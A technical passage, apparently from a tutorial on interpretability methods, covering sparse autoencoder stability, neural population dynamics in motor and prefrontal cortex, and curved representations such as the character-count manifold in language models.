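The TopK SAE had the best reconstruction of these four but the least stable features. It still left about 11% of the variance unexplained, and as the PCA example showed, a small share of the variance can contain the variable a researcher needs. More training made the features more stable, but about 8% of the TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. The percentages also depend on the definition of a match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), for instance, includes a stricter count in which a feature's encoder and decoder weights must both match.

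Unstable features had less effect on the model than stable ones. They were active less often, and their descriptions more often mentioned punctuation or fragments of words. To allow for their rarity, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing the stable ones.

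#### Why subspaces are more reproducible

Two SAEs can find the same region of state space but divide it up differently. Suppose one finds three features along the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another finds

(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3.

The features within each set are perpendicular to one another, and both sets span the same three-dimensional space. But the largest cosine between a feature in one set and a feature in the other is 0.67, so no feature from one set counts as reappearing in the other.

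Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that this happens in real SAEs. The subspace spanned by one SAE's unstable features also described the unstable features in other SAEs well. In artificial data with 32 dimensions, they placed 80 features in varied directions and confined another 20 to a single plane. The SAEs found the 80 almost perfectly every time, but a feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Curved features may add to the problem, because different families of SAE features can cover the same curve.

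The paper doesn't claim that this explains every unstable feature. The shared region also has an effective dimensionality of roughly 60% of the state space, so knowing the region does little to identify any particular feature. Still, the finding means that a missing feature is weak evidence that the underlying information is missing.

Researchers can partly address this by training several SAEs and relying on the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues built a new SAE from the most stable features of several others. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. Repeated training also helps researchers identify features that only look meaningful. When Gerasimov's team trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, many features still received descriptions that scored well, but few features were stable.

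### Matching the method to the question

| Question | Method | What it needs | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which patterns account for most of the variation? | PCA | Activations | The leading components change with the inputs or the scale of the units |
| How does average activity differ between two conditions? | Difference of means | Labels, with other variables balanced | The direction changes when the balance of other variables changes |
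| Can a weighted sum recover a known variable? | Regression or a linear probe | Labels, and separate data for testing | Accuracy falls on new data |
| Which unlabelled properties might the activity contain? | SAE | A very large set of activations | Features disappear in a new training run, or the reconstruction is poor |
| Are the unit axes special? | Comparison with random rotations | Activations, and labels or a second network to match | Rotation makes no difference |

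## Following population activity through time

PCA, linear probes and sparse autoencoders ignore the order of activation vectors, so shuffling a recording in time would not change the directions they find. But in the brain, and in any *recurrent network* (an artificial network that feeds its activity back into itself at each step), the current state helps to determine the next one. The path of the activity can therefore show how a network computes, as well as what it encodes.

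### One value, two meanings

Suppose the activations of two units are x = cos θ and y = sin θ, and the angle θ increases steadily. Together the units trace a circle through state space. The value x = 0.5 occurs twice on each lap, at 60° and at 300°:

| θ | x | y | Direction of change in x | x after another 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.5 | 0.87 | Falling | 0 |
| 300° | 0.5 | −0.87 | Rising | 0.87 |

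If we knew only that x was 0.5, our best guess for its later value would be 0.43, which is midway between the two possible values and never correct. Knowing y removes the ambiguity, because x falls whenever y is positive and rises whenever y is negative. But x and y are uncorrelated over a full lap, so y would look irrelevant to x if we checked only their correlation.

Two successive readings of x would also show which way it was moving, but only if they were precise. Suppose each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. Between 60° and 65°, x falls by only 0.08, while the error in the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of 0.28. The two possible values of y are 1.73 apart, so one noisy reading of y is nearly always enough to distinguish them.

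### Estimating a path from one trial

A simple way to estimate the path on a single trial is to smooth each neuron's spikes with a kernel and then apply PCA. *Gaussian-process factor analysis for low-dimensional single-trial analysis of neural population activity*, by Yu, Cunningham and colleagues, points out several weaknesses of this method. Researchers often choose the kernel's width by guesswork and use the same width for every neuron. PCA also tends to follow the most active neurons, whose spike counts vary most, and it can't separate random spiking from a real change in the population's state.

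#### Gaussian-process factor analysis

Yu and colleagues' alternative, GPFA, carries out both steps together. It assumes that a few hidden variables drive all the recorded neurons:

yₜ = Cxₜ + d + eₜ.

Here yₜ lists the square roots of the neurons' spike counts in time bin t, and xₜ is the population's position in a space with far fewer dimensions than there are neurons. The matrix C specifies how strongly each neuron reflects each dimension, d contains the neurons' baselines, and eₜ is independent noise with a separate variance for each neuron. Taking square roots makes the noise variance depend much less on how active a neuron is.

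GPFA also assumes that the position changes smoothly. Apart from a tiny noise term, the correlation between a hidden variable's values at times t₁ and t₂ is

exp(−(t₁ − t₂)² / 2τ²).

With a timescale τ of 100 milliseconds, values 20 milliseconds apart have a correlation of 0.98, and values 300 milliseconds apart have a correlation of 0.01. Each hidden variable has its own timescale, fitted to the data. Fitting alternates between estimating the path using the current values of C, d, the noise variances and the timescales, and updating those values to fit the estimated path.

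The estimate is easiest to follow with one hidden variable and one time bin. If neuron i has weight cᵢ, baseline dᵢ and noise variance rᵢ, the best estimate of x is

x̂ = Σ(cᵢ/rᵢ)(yᵢ − dᵢ) / (1 + Σcᵢ²/rᵢ).

A neuron counts for more if it reflects x strongly and has little noise. Before any recording, x has a variance of 1. One neuron with c = 0.2 and r = 0.25 would reduce this variance only to 0.86, but 61 such neurons would reduce it to 0.09. The full method also uses the other time bins in the trial, including later ones, so it can blur the timing of events, as a Gaussian kernel can.

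Yu and colleagues tested GPFA on 61 single neurons and small clusters recorded together in a monkey's motor and premotor cortex while the monkey planned and made reaches. They hid one neuron at a time, predicted its activity from the others, and measured the error on trials they had not used for fitting. GPFA predicted at least as well as smoothing followed by dimension reduction, whatever the kernel width or number of dimensions. It reduced the error by at most a few per cent, partly because no method can predict the random part of the hidden neuron's spiking. The lowest error came from fitting 15 dimensions and keeping the 10 that explained the most. Across the 14 reach targets, the best number to keep ranged from 8 to 12.

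#### Learning the rule behind the path

GPFA's smoothness assumption works equally well in either direction of time. It says nothing about where the activity will go next from a particular state. LFADS (latent factor analysis via dynamical systems), which Pandarinath, O’Shea and colleagues introduced in *Inferring single-trial neural population dynamics using sequential auto-encoders* (2018), learns this rule with a recurrent network. *Improved interpretability in LFADS models using a learned, context-dependent per-trial bias* (2025) writes out the steps:

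gₜ = RNN(gₜ₋₁, uₜ), fₜ = W₁gₜ + b, rₜ = exp(W₂fₜ).

The model's encoder reads all the spikes in a trial and estimates a starting state, g₀. A recurrent network generates each state, gₜ, from the previous state and any outside inputs, uₜ, that the encoder infers. A small set of factors, fₜ, summarises the state and determines the firing rates, rₜ. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded spikes as probable as possible under these rates, with a penalty that limits how much the encoder can tailor the starting state to each trial.

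If two neurons followed the circle in the earlier example, the starting angle and one rotation rule would determine their rates throughout the trial. Spikes at any moment would help estimate the starting angle. Because the same network has to generate every trial, it tends to discard spikes that don't fit a recurring pattern.

In recordings from motor cortex, Pandarinath and colleagues predicted arm movements more accurately from LFADS rates than from separately smoothed neurons or GPFA. LFADS assumes that neural activity follows a repeatable rule, so it helps most when that is true. *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp* (2020) compared LFADS with smoothing by a 20-millisecond Gaussian kernel and found that LFADS improved movement predictions much more for reaching than for grasping.

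A flexible recurrent network can predict activity well and still be hard to interpret. Rosinski, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Latent Neural Dynamics with Recognition-Parametrised Gaussian Process Dynamical Systems*, address this with a model called RP-GPdyn, which learns the *fixed points* directly. These are the states at which activity would stop changing. The researchers tested the model on an equation that behaves like a ball rolling between two valleys with friction:

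dz₁/dt = z₂, dz₂/dt = z₁ − z₁³ − 0.3z₂.

Both rates of change are zero when z₂ = 0 and z₁ is −1, 0 or 1. The ball comes to rest in a valley at −1 or 1, but a slight push sends it away from the ridge at 0. RP-GPdyn recovered all three points from indirect observations and identified which were stable.

The model also makes no assumption about the type of random variation in spiking. LFADS usually assumes that each spike is independent of the neuron's earlier spikes, given its rate, but real neurons may fire in bursts or fall silent briefly after a spike. Rosinski and colleagues added these effects to 50 simulated neurons, for which the true hidden path was known. RP-GPdyn recovered the path and predicted its future better than SING, another recent method based on Gaussian processes.

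### Rotations in the motor cortex

The idea that the motor cortex acts as a dynamical system, in which present activity drives later activity, appeared as early as 1992 (Simons Foundation, 2020), but testing it required recordings from many neurons. In *Neural population dynamics during reaching* (2012), Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues found a simple pattern in the joint activity of neurons that looked very irregular individually.

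Four monkeys prepared a reach, waited for a signal and then moved. The researchers recorded 469 neurons one or a few at a time, and made another 364 recordings of single neurons or small clusters with implanted electrode arrays. They averaged each neuron's firing rate over repeats of the same reach. Most of the rates rose and fell several times, in patterns that differed widely between neurons. A neuron's preferred reach during preparation was almost unrelated to its preferred reach during movement.

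To look for a rule shared by all the reaches, the researchers reduced the population's activity to its first six principal components and fitted

dx/dt = Mx.

The vector x is the population's state, and M is a matrix that predicts how the state will change. They required M to be *skew-symmetric*, meaning that M = −Mᵀ. For a circle turning at speed ω,

M = [[0, −ω], [ω, 0]],

which gives dx/dt = −ωy and dy/dt = ωx.

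If the state x follows ẋ = Mx, any skew-symmetric matrix M (one with Mᵀ = −M) produces rotation. The squared length of x changes at the rate 2xᵀMx. Transposing xᵀMx leaves it unchanged because it is a single number, but also reverses its sign because Mᵀ = −M, so it must be zero. The state therefore stays at a constant distance from the origin and always moves at right angles to its position vector.

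Churchland and colleagues found that the state rotated in the same direction for every reach, even for reaches in opposite directions. The preparatory state largely determined where the rotation began and how large it was. The strongest plane of rotation captured 28% of the variance on average, about as much as the second and third principal components together (29%), so the rotation was one of the largest patterns in the data. Most data sets had two or three such planes, each with a different speed of rotation, which together captured 50% to 70% of the variance.

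The researchers also compared the skew-symmetric fit with the best fit from any matrix, because variance within a plane doesn't show how well rotation explains the motion there. The skew-symmetric fit was nearly as good. They then simulated neurons that responded to the speed and direction of the hand, and others that responded to a mixture of its position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Neither simulated population rotated consistently, and neither did the muscle activity recorded from the monkeys. The activity of neurons tuned to the hand's velocity should change faster during faster reaches, but the state of the recorded neurons turned at about the same speed and made larger loops.

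Muscle activity could still come from rotations. The researchers reproduced the activity of a shoulder muscle by adding one fast and one slow rotation, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. The brain could therefore build movements this way, but this result doesn't show that it does.

#### Is the rotation a by-product?

Smooth signals often look cyclical, and neurons that share patterns can make a population look orderly, so rotations might follow from simpler features of the data. Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham tested this in *Structure in neural population recordings* (2017). They generated *surrogate data*, random data with the same means as the real recordings and the same covariances across times, neurons and conditions, but no other structure. Rotations were significantly stronger in the real motor cortex data than in the surrogates, so these features alone were not enough to explain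 them.

The test doesn't rule out another explanation, because the surrogates don't preserve the order in which neurons fire. *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings* (2019) argues that rotations appear whenever neurons reach their peak rates one after another, in the same order across conditions. Its simulations produced rotations from such a sequence without any realistic model of the motor cortex.

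The mathematics supports this point. Suppose neuron i follows the same wave as the others but with its own delay, φᵢ:

cos(ωt − φᵢ) = cos φᵢ cos ωt + sin φᵢ sin ωt.

The population's state is then cos ωt times one fixed direction, whose weights are cos φᵢ, plus sin ωt times another, whose weights are sin φᵢ. If the delays are evenly spread, the two directions are perpendicular and equally long, so the state traces a circle. So a sequence and a rotation can describe the same activity. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* found rotations in a recurrent network trained on a decision task that involved no reaching and also interpreted them as a by-product of sequential activity.

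Researchers still dispute whether the motor cortex generates the sequence itself. In *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure*, Seely, Kaufman and colleagues (2016) tested whether a few patterns across neurons or a few patterns across conditions better describe the data. The first is expected if neurons follow outside variables, and the second if activity follows its own rule from different starting states. Among the models they tested, only those with internal dynamics had the structure seen in the motor cortex. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* (2016) also favours dynamics over tuning to movement. This evidence weighs against tuning to movement, but a rule that describes the activity could still depend on signals from outside the region.

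*Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* (2021) supports the idea that rotations can arise from a larger loop involving the limb and other parts of the brain. When five monkeys resisted sudden pushes to the arm, rotations appeared in both their motor cortex and their somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the body. Artificial networks controlling a simulated arm also produced rotations, even without recurrent connections, because signals from the arm closed the loop. During voluntary reaches, however, Churchland and colleagues observed about 150 milliseconds of changing activity before the hand moved. Feedback from the movement can't explain this early activity, although inputs from other brain regions might.

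*Neural population dynamics in human motor cortex during movements* (2015) reported structure similar to that seen in monkeys in two people with motor neurone disease. The 2020 comparison of reaching and grasping, however, did not find such dynamics during grasping. The rotations are well established as a description of activity during reaching, but their cause is much less certain. Brain–computer interfaces provide a more direct test, because they let researchers ask an animal to change the path its neural activity takes.

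### Preparing without moving

Many neurons in the motor cortex are active while an animal prepares a reach, so it isn't obvious why the arm stays still. One explanation is that the muscles respond only to some combinations of neurons. Suppose the output to a muscle is a₁ + a₂, the sum of two neurons' changes in firing rate from baseline:

| Stage | a₁ | a₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 3 | −3 | 0 |
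| Movement | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The first neuron behaves identically in both stages. The preparatory activity has no effect on the muscle because its direction, (1, −1), is perpendicular to the direction that drives it, (1, 1). A population with more neurons than outputs always has such directions. Hennig (2018) discusses this redundancy as one way the brain may prepare movements without making them.

*Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex* (Elsayed, Lara and colleagues, 2016) reports evidence for this arrangement in monkeys. Activity during preparation and activity during movement occupied separate, perpendicular sets of dimensions in the same population. The correlations between neurons also changed, so two neurons that behaved alike during preparation might not do so during movement.

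Nearly perpendicular directions are common by chance in a large population. With N neurons, the typical cosine between two random directions is about 1/√N, or 0.1 for 100 neurons. Elsayed and colleagues therefore compared the overlap between the preparatory and movement dimensions with the overlap between random sets of dimensions, and found it was smaller. They also found that activity in the preparatory dimensions predicted later activity in the movement dimensions. This link fits Churchland and colleagues' finding that the preparatory state sets up the rotation.

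The same arrangement can separate other signals. *Motor cortex signals for each arm are mixed across hemispheres and neurons* (2019) reports that many neurons respond during movements of either arm, but that the population carries each arm's signals in different dimensions.

### Choosing which evidence counts

Perpendicular directions can separate signals, but a network must also select which signals to use. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013), Mante, Sussillo and colleagues studied how monkeys select evidence when the relevant evidence changes from trial to trial.

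Two monkeys, A and F, watched a cloud of red and green dots for 750 milliseconds. Some of the dots moved together to the left or right. A cue indicated whether the monkey should report the main direction of motion or the more common colour, which it did by looking at one of two targets. Motion and colour could favour different targets, so the monkey had to ignore whichever feature was irrelevant. Both animals did this well, over about 163,000 trials for monkey A and 124,000 for monkey F.

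The researchers recorded from the frontal eye field, which helps direct the eyes, and surrounding cortex. They analysed 388 single neurons and 1,014 small clusters of neurons, mostly recorded in separate sessions, so the paths of population activity are averages over trials. Single neurons typically responded to a mixture of motion, colour, context and the coming choice. To separate these variables, the researchers kept the first 12 principal components of the average activity, used regression to find a direction for each variable, and made the four directions perpendicular. When they repeated the analysis on each half of the trials, the paths from one half explained 94% of the variance in the other.

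While the dots were visible, the state moved gradually along the choice direction. Motion and colour also pushed it sideways along their own directions, in proportion to the strength of the evidence. In monkey A this happened even when the evidence was irrelevant. Strong irrelevant motion pushed the state further along the motion direction than moderate relevant motion did, yet it had almost no effect on the choice.

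This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the brain filters out irrelevant evidence before it reaches the prefrontal cortex. The directions for motion, colour and choice also stayed much the same in both contexts. That counts against two further explanations, in which the brain turns the relevant evidence towards the choice direction or turns the choice direction towards the evidence. The location of the paths in state space did change with context.

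Monkey F gave the same result for motion, but its colour signal lay almost along the choice direction. Early filtering could therefore explain how monkey F handled colour, but the data could not confirm this.

#### A network trained on the task

To find a mechanism that could produce these paths, Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent network on a similar task. At each step, every unit received noisy signals for motion and colour, plus a signal for the context. The researchers trained the network only to output +1 or −1 at the end, according to the relevant evidence, and didn't fit it to the monkeys' neurons.

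The trained network showed all the main features of the recordings, including the strong response to irrelevant evidence. However, its motion and colour signals lasted as long as the input, whereas the monkeys' signals faded earlier. A network of this kind can therefore solve the task with similar activity, but the monkeys may use a different mechanism.

Because the researchers had the network's equations, they could look for its fixed points. If F(x) is the rate at which the state x changes without motion or colour input, a fixed point satisfies F(x) = 0. A common way to find fixed points is to start from many states and adjust each one to minimise the speed, |F(x)|. This method suits recurrent networks better than transformers, because a recurrent network applies the same rule at each step, while each transformer layer has its own weights.

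In each context, the fixed points lay close together along a line in the choice direction. The state could rest at almost any point on the line, so its position could store the evidence received so far. Such a line is called a *line attractor* because activity pushed off it soon returns. At each end was a more stable fixed point, one for each choice.

#### How the network selects evidence

The researchers then examined small movements around each fixed point. Close to a fixed point, a nonlinear network behaves almost like a linear one:

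dδ/dt = Jδ,

where δ is the displacement from the fixed point. The matrix J, or *Jacobian*, contains the effect of a small change in each unit on the rate of change of every unit. Replacing the full equations with this approximation is *linearisation*. The eigenvalues of J describe what happens to a displacement. It shrinks along a direction whose eigenvalue is negative, grows along one whose eigenvalue is positive, and persists where the eigenvalue is zero.

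Two dimensions are enough to show how this can select evidence. Let p be the position along the line attractor and q the displacement away from it, and suppose that

J = [[0, k], [0, −1]], so dp/dt = kq and dq/dt = −q.

After a brief pulse moves the state to (p₀, q₀), q fades to zero. While it fades, it pushes p by a total of kq₀, so the state comes to rest at p₀ + kq₀. Let a motion pulse be (1, 1) and a colour pulse (1, −1), and let the context set k:

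| Context | k | Final position after a motion pulse | Final position after a colour pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Colour | −1 | 0 | 2 |

Each pulse initially moves the state by 1 along the line. As the state returns to the line, the network doubles the effect of the relevant pulse and cancels the effect of the irrelevant one.

The final position is the weighted sum of p₀ and q₀ with weights (1, k), which Mante and colleagues call the *selection vector*. It is parallel to the motion pulse and perpendicular to the colour pulse in the motion context, and the reverse in the colour context. In their network, too, the selection vector turned towards whichever input was relevant. In general, if r points along the line attractor and l is the selection vector, then Jr = 0 and lᵀJ = 0, and a pulse b produces a lasting movement of

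r(lᵀb) / (lᵀr).

The network's connections are the same in both contexts, but each unit's output is a curved function of its input, so its sensitivity to a small change depends on how active it already is. The context signal moves the population to another part of state space, which changes these sensitivities and therefore J. This may explain why the monkeys' activity is separated by context. The selection vector depends on the whole population, so examining one unit's response to motion would reveal only a small part of this mechanism.

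### Different solutions to the same task

Networks trained differently can use different fixed points. Mante and colleagues trained one version of their network without internal noise and only on strong evidence, so it had little need to add up evidence over time. It developed an unstable fixed point between two stable ones instead of a line attractor. Another version, trained to produce a signal of growing urgency to decide, had one stable fixed point in each context and a curve of slowly changing states. Both versions still selected the relevant input with a selection vector.

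Selection could also work by changing the inputs. Write b₁ and b₂ for the same evidence as it arrives in two contexts, and l₁ and l₂ for the selection vectors. The difference in its effect is

l₁ᵀb₁ − l₂ᵀb₂ = ½(l₁ + l₂)ᵀ(b₁ − b₂) + (l₁ − l₂)ᵀ½(b₁ + b₂).

The first term comes from a change in the input and the second from a change in the selection vector. Either term, or both together, could produce the same behaviour.

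A change in the input might be hard to see. Suppose the selection vector is (1, 10) in both contexts, and a motion pulse is (1, 0.1) when motion is relevant but (1, −0.1) when it isn't. The final positions are 2 and 0, as in the earlier table, although the pulse barely differs between contexts. The network amplifies the small difference as the state returns to the line.

In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) fitted linear dynamical models directly to recordings from monkeys' prefrontal neurons and could not tell which of these possibilities was correct. A model in which only the inputs changed with context fitted as well as one whose recurrent dynamics changed, and the input changes it needed were subtle. This weakens the 2013 argument against changes in the input, because similar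 motion signals in both contexts rule out strong filtering but not a small change that the network amplifies.

Zhang, Feng and Min (2025), in *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, showed that a network's connections limit how it can select evidence. They studied networks whose recurrent connections act through only a few patterns of activity. With a single pattern, a network could select evidence only by changing its effective input. Changing the selection vector required additional patterns. Two networks can therefore make the same choices with different connections and different ways of selecting evidence.

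Animals seem to differ as well. In *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, Marino Pagan and colleagues trained rats to judge either the location or the pitch of a series of sounds, depending on the context. The rats performed similarly well, but differences in their neural activity and in when evidence influenced their choices suggested that they used different mixtures of mechanisms. Monkey F's unusual colour signal may be another example, but it comes from only one animal.

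The paths may also be more complicated than the 2013 analysis suggested. In *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020) used a method that allows each variable several directions, and found that prefrontal activity first accumulated along a straight path and then rotated. A single fixed direction for each variable would capture the early accumulation well but miss much of the later rotation.

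## Following a language model's activity across tokens and layers

A recurrent network applies the same rule at every step, so its steps form a natural time axis. A transformer has no single equivalent, so researchers can order its activation vectors by token position, layer or conversation turn. Their choice affects what they can learn from the resulting path.

### What can stand in for time

| Ordering | One step | What the path can show | Main difficulty |
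|---|---|---|---|
| Token position | The next token, at the same layer | How activity changes as the model reads more text | Every step brings new input |
| Layer | The next layer, at the same token | How the network turns one input into a prediction | Every layer has its own weights |
| Conversation turn | The end of the next message | Slow changes over a long exchange | There are few points, and messages differ in length and subject |

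Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, write the change from one layer to the next as

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + fₗ(hₗ),

where hₗ is the residual stream at layer l and fₗ(hₗ) is what the next block of the network adds. If f were the same in every layer, a state with f(h) = 0 would be a fixed point, like those in Mante and colleagues' recurrent network. But f changes from layer to layer. Suppose the stream were a single number, with f₁(h) = 1 − h and f₂(h) = 3 − h. The first layer would leave h = 1 unchanged, and the second would move it to 3. The path also ends at the last layer, so there is no later state for the activity to settle into.

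Tokens are closer than layers to the steps of a recurrent network, because the model uses the same weights at every position. However, the vector at one token doesn't determine the vector at the next, even if we know what the next token is, because attention also draws on all the earlier tokens. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) found that, at the layer it calls predictive, the direction in which the hidden state moved from one word to the next had almost no tendency to persist.

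Changes in the text can also look like changes in how the model works. Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, recorded 128 components of GPT-2-medium's activity while it generated 256 tokens. Their score combined two measures from brain research: how long fluctuations persist, and how much the synchrony between components varies. Ordinary answers to reasoning prompts scored higher than answers to the same prompts with very random sampling. After correction for multiple comparisons, the ordinary answers did not differ significantly in score from repetitive text or from answers by two damaged versions of the model. Sampling affects activations only through the text, so the text must account for the one significant difference.

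### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces one quantity through Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Many documents have a fixed line width, so a model predicting their text has to predict where each line will break. The model receives only a list of tokens, without their lengths in characters.

In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, a line can hold 50 characters, and the current line has 42, ending with "atomic number 13, also called". The next word, "aluminum", would bring it to 51 with the space, so the model should predict a line break. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which would fit because it brings the line to only 46 characters.

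The researchers removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, Claude predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability.

#### A curve and the features that cover it

A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 explained 98.5% of the variance in the character count, but the activations varied with the count along several directions. When the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA, they needed six components to capture 95% of the variance. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve, which looked like a helix in the first three components. A linear probe can predict the count very accurately from position along the helix's axis without detecting how the curve turns around it.

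Gurnee and colleagues also trained a large sparse dictionary, similar to an SAE, with 10 million features. Ten of these followed the character count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters, and another from about 45 to 65. Two were active across most counts, and the ranges were wider at higher counts. The features resemble *place cells*, neurons in the hippocampus that each fire when an animal is in a particular part of a room. Together, the ten features reconstructed the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

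A curve that bends through six dimensions can represent 150 counts, keeping neighbouring counts distinct without making some vectors much longer than others. If the counts were stored along a single direction, either the largest activations would have to be very large or neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would require 150 dimensions.

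#### How the model compares the count with the line width

An attention head computes a *query* vector from the current token and a *key* vector from each earlier token. It takes the most information from tokens whose keys have the largest dot products with the query. In Claude, the activity at a line-break token represents the width of the line it ends, and the representations of different widths form a curve similar to the one for the character count.

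A circle shows why curves make the comparison easy. Put the count i at an angle of 2i degrees and the width w at an angle of 2w degrees. Their dot product is cos(2(w − i)°). If a head rotates the count by a further 10°, this becomes

cos(2(w − i − 5)°),

which is largest when exactly five characters remain. The same rotation works for every width. If both numbers lay on a straight line, their dot product would be proportional to i × w, which has no peak when the line is nearly full.

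A single circle gives an imprecise answer, because being ten characters away from the target lowers the dot product only from 1 to 0.94. Adding circles that turn faster makes the peak sharper. The table compares one circle with three, which turn by 2°, 4° and 6° per character and occupy six dimensions in total:

| Characters from the target | One circle | Average of three circles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
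| 10 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 0.50 | −0.33 |
| 60 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 90 | −1 | −0.33 |

The average of three circles falls below zero, recovers and falls again. Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern, called *ringing*, in Claude and showed that it arises when many distinct values share a few dimensions. A combination of circles also describes the real curve well, explaining at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components.

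One attention head in Claude aligned each character count with a slightly larger line width, so it attended strongly to the previous line break when the current line was almost full. On its own, this head gave similar outputs when 5 or 17 characters remained. Other heads used different offsets, and the sum of their outputs differed between these two cases. The researchers compare the resulting features to *boundary cells*, which fire when an animal is a certain distance from a wall.

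Later layers represented the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a single weighted sum could subtract one from the other. On real text, such a sum was higher for a token that came before a line break than for one that did not about 91% of the time.

#### How the model computes the count

Several attention heads together produce the count. Each important head in the first layer attends only to the previous line break for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. This gives a rough measure of how many tokens the line contains. Each head multiplies this by an average token length of about four characters and adjusts the result if the tokens it attends to are unusually long or short.

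The output of each of these heads lies almost along a straight line, but the sum of their outputs follows a curve. Five heads in the first layer predicted the count with an R² (share of variance explained) of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers reached 0.97.

#### Changing the count

To test whether Claude used the curve, Gurnee and colleagues zeroed the activity in the count's subspace at one early layer. Predictions became much worse only when the next token was a line break. They compared this with removing a random subspace of the same size.

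They then changed the count for the "aluminum" example while leaving the text alone. If μ₄₂ is the average activation for 42 characters and μ_c is the average for some other count c, the new activation is

a − μ₄₂ + μ_c.

The researchers made this change at three adjacent early layers for the last token, and a matching change for the token before it. Changing only six dimensions altered whether the model predicted a line break.

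The researchers also used the mechanism to predict an unusual mistake. Some of the counting heads attend to the characters "@@", which mark positions in files that list changes to computer code. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" text disrupted the prediction of a line break, even though the line length stayed the same. The researchers tried 180 two-character strings in the same place. The line break, which originally had a probability of 0.79, remained the top prediction for most of them. The few strings that disrupted it substantially were mostly related to code or used as separators. Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to have larger effects.

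These experiments give unusually good evidence that a model uses a curved representation. The researchers left open how Claude combines the widths of several earlier lines. The method also depended on knowing which quantity to measure. Gurnee and colleagues made little progress at first with probes, because they were looking for a mixture of position and line width that the model does not represent cleanly. They learned from sparse features that these were separate quantities.

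#### Reproductions in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same curve in models with public weights. It wrapped 1,000 web documents into 150-character lines, measured how often each model predicted the line breaks, and fitted linear probes for the character count at every layer. It then applied PCA to the average activations at the best layer.

| Model | Breaks predicted correctly | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance in first three components |
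|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12.3% to 19.7% (four sizes) | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B had an R² of 0.79 at layer 5, and its average activations also formed a smooth curve. In Llama and Gemma-2, SAE features peaked at different positions and together covered almost the whole line, much like the features in Claude. Automatic descriptions of the features often did not mention position.

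Model size doesn't explain why some models predict line breaks better than others. The largest GPT-2 predicted only 19.7% of them, far fewer than the smaller Pythia-410m. T-Tech suspects training data matters more. The fit of a linear probe doesn't reliably indicate performance either. Gemma-3-4B's best probe had an R² of only 0.49, although models in its family predicted 64% to 75% of breaks. The signal peaked later than in Claude, and never in the first two layers.

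T-Tech's curves are harder to interpret because every line had the same width, 150 characters. The count therefore also determines how many characters remain, so a probe can't distinguish the two. T-Tech did not test the attention heads or change the activations. Its results show that similar curves are common in open models, but they don't show that these models compare the count with the line width as Claude does.

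### When the numbers suddenly change

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a quantity that a model has to estimate gradually. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn from a normal distribution. The model reads each number as one token, so its next-token probabilities form a distribution over numbers, with a mean and a standard deviation. After about 100 numbers, this distribution closely matched the one the numbers were drawn from.

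The researchers used PCA to plot the residual stream at layer 14, at the commas where the model predicts the next number. As the true mean increased from 300 to 700 with a fixed standard deviation of 100, the activations traced a curve. Increasing the standard deviation from 20 to 200, with the mean fixed at 500, produced a second curve roughly perpendicular to the first. Models from the Llama, LFM and OLMo families produced similar curves.

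Linear probes could still identify the mean. A probe that chose among nine means was 87% accurate at the first layer and 99% accurate at layer 15. But a probe trained to distinguish a mean of 300 from a mean of 350 became less accurate when tested on pairs of larger means. The useful direction changes along the curve, so no single direction measures the mean equally well everywhere.

The two curves also do not combine by simple addition. The researchers added the movement caused by changing the mean to the movement caused by changing the standard deviation, but the sum did not match the activations when both changed. The linear representation hypothesis would need at least some extra terms to describe how these two estimates interact.

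#### The path after the switch

To see how the estimates change, Sarfati and colleagues gave the model 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300 and then switched the mean to 700. The true standard deviation stayed at 100. The mean of the model's predictions moved quickly to 700, but their standard deviation rose sharply and took about 300 tokens to return to 100.

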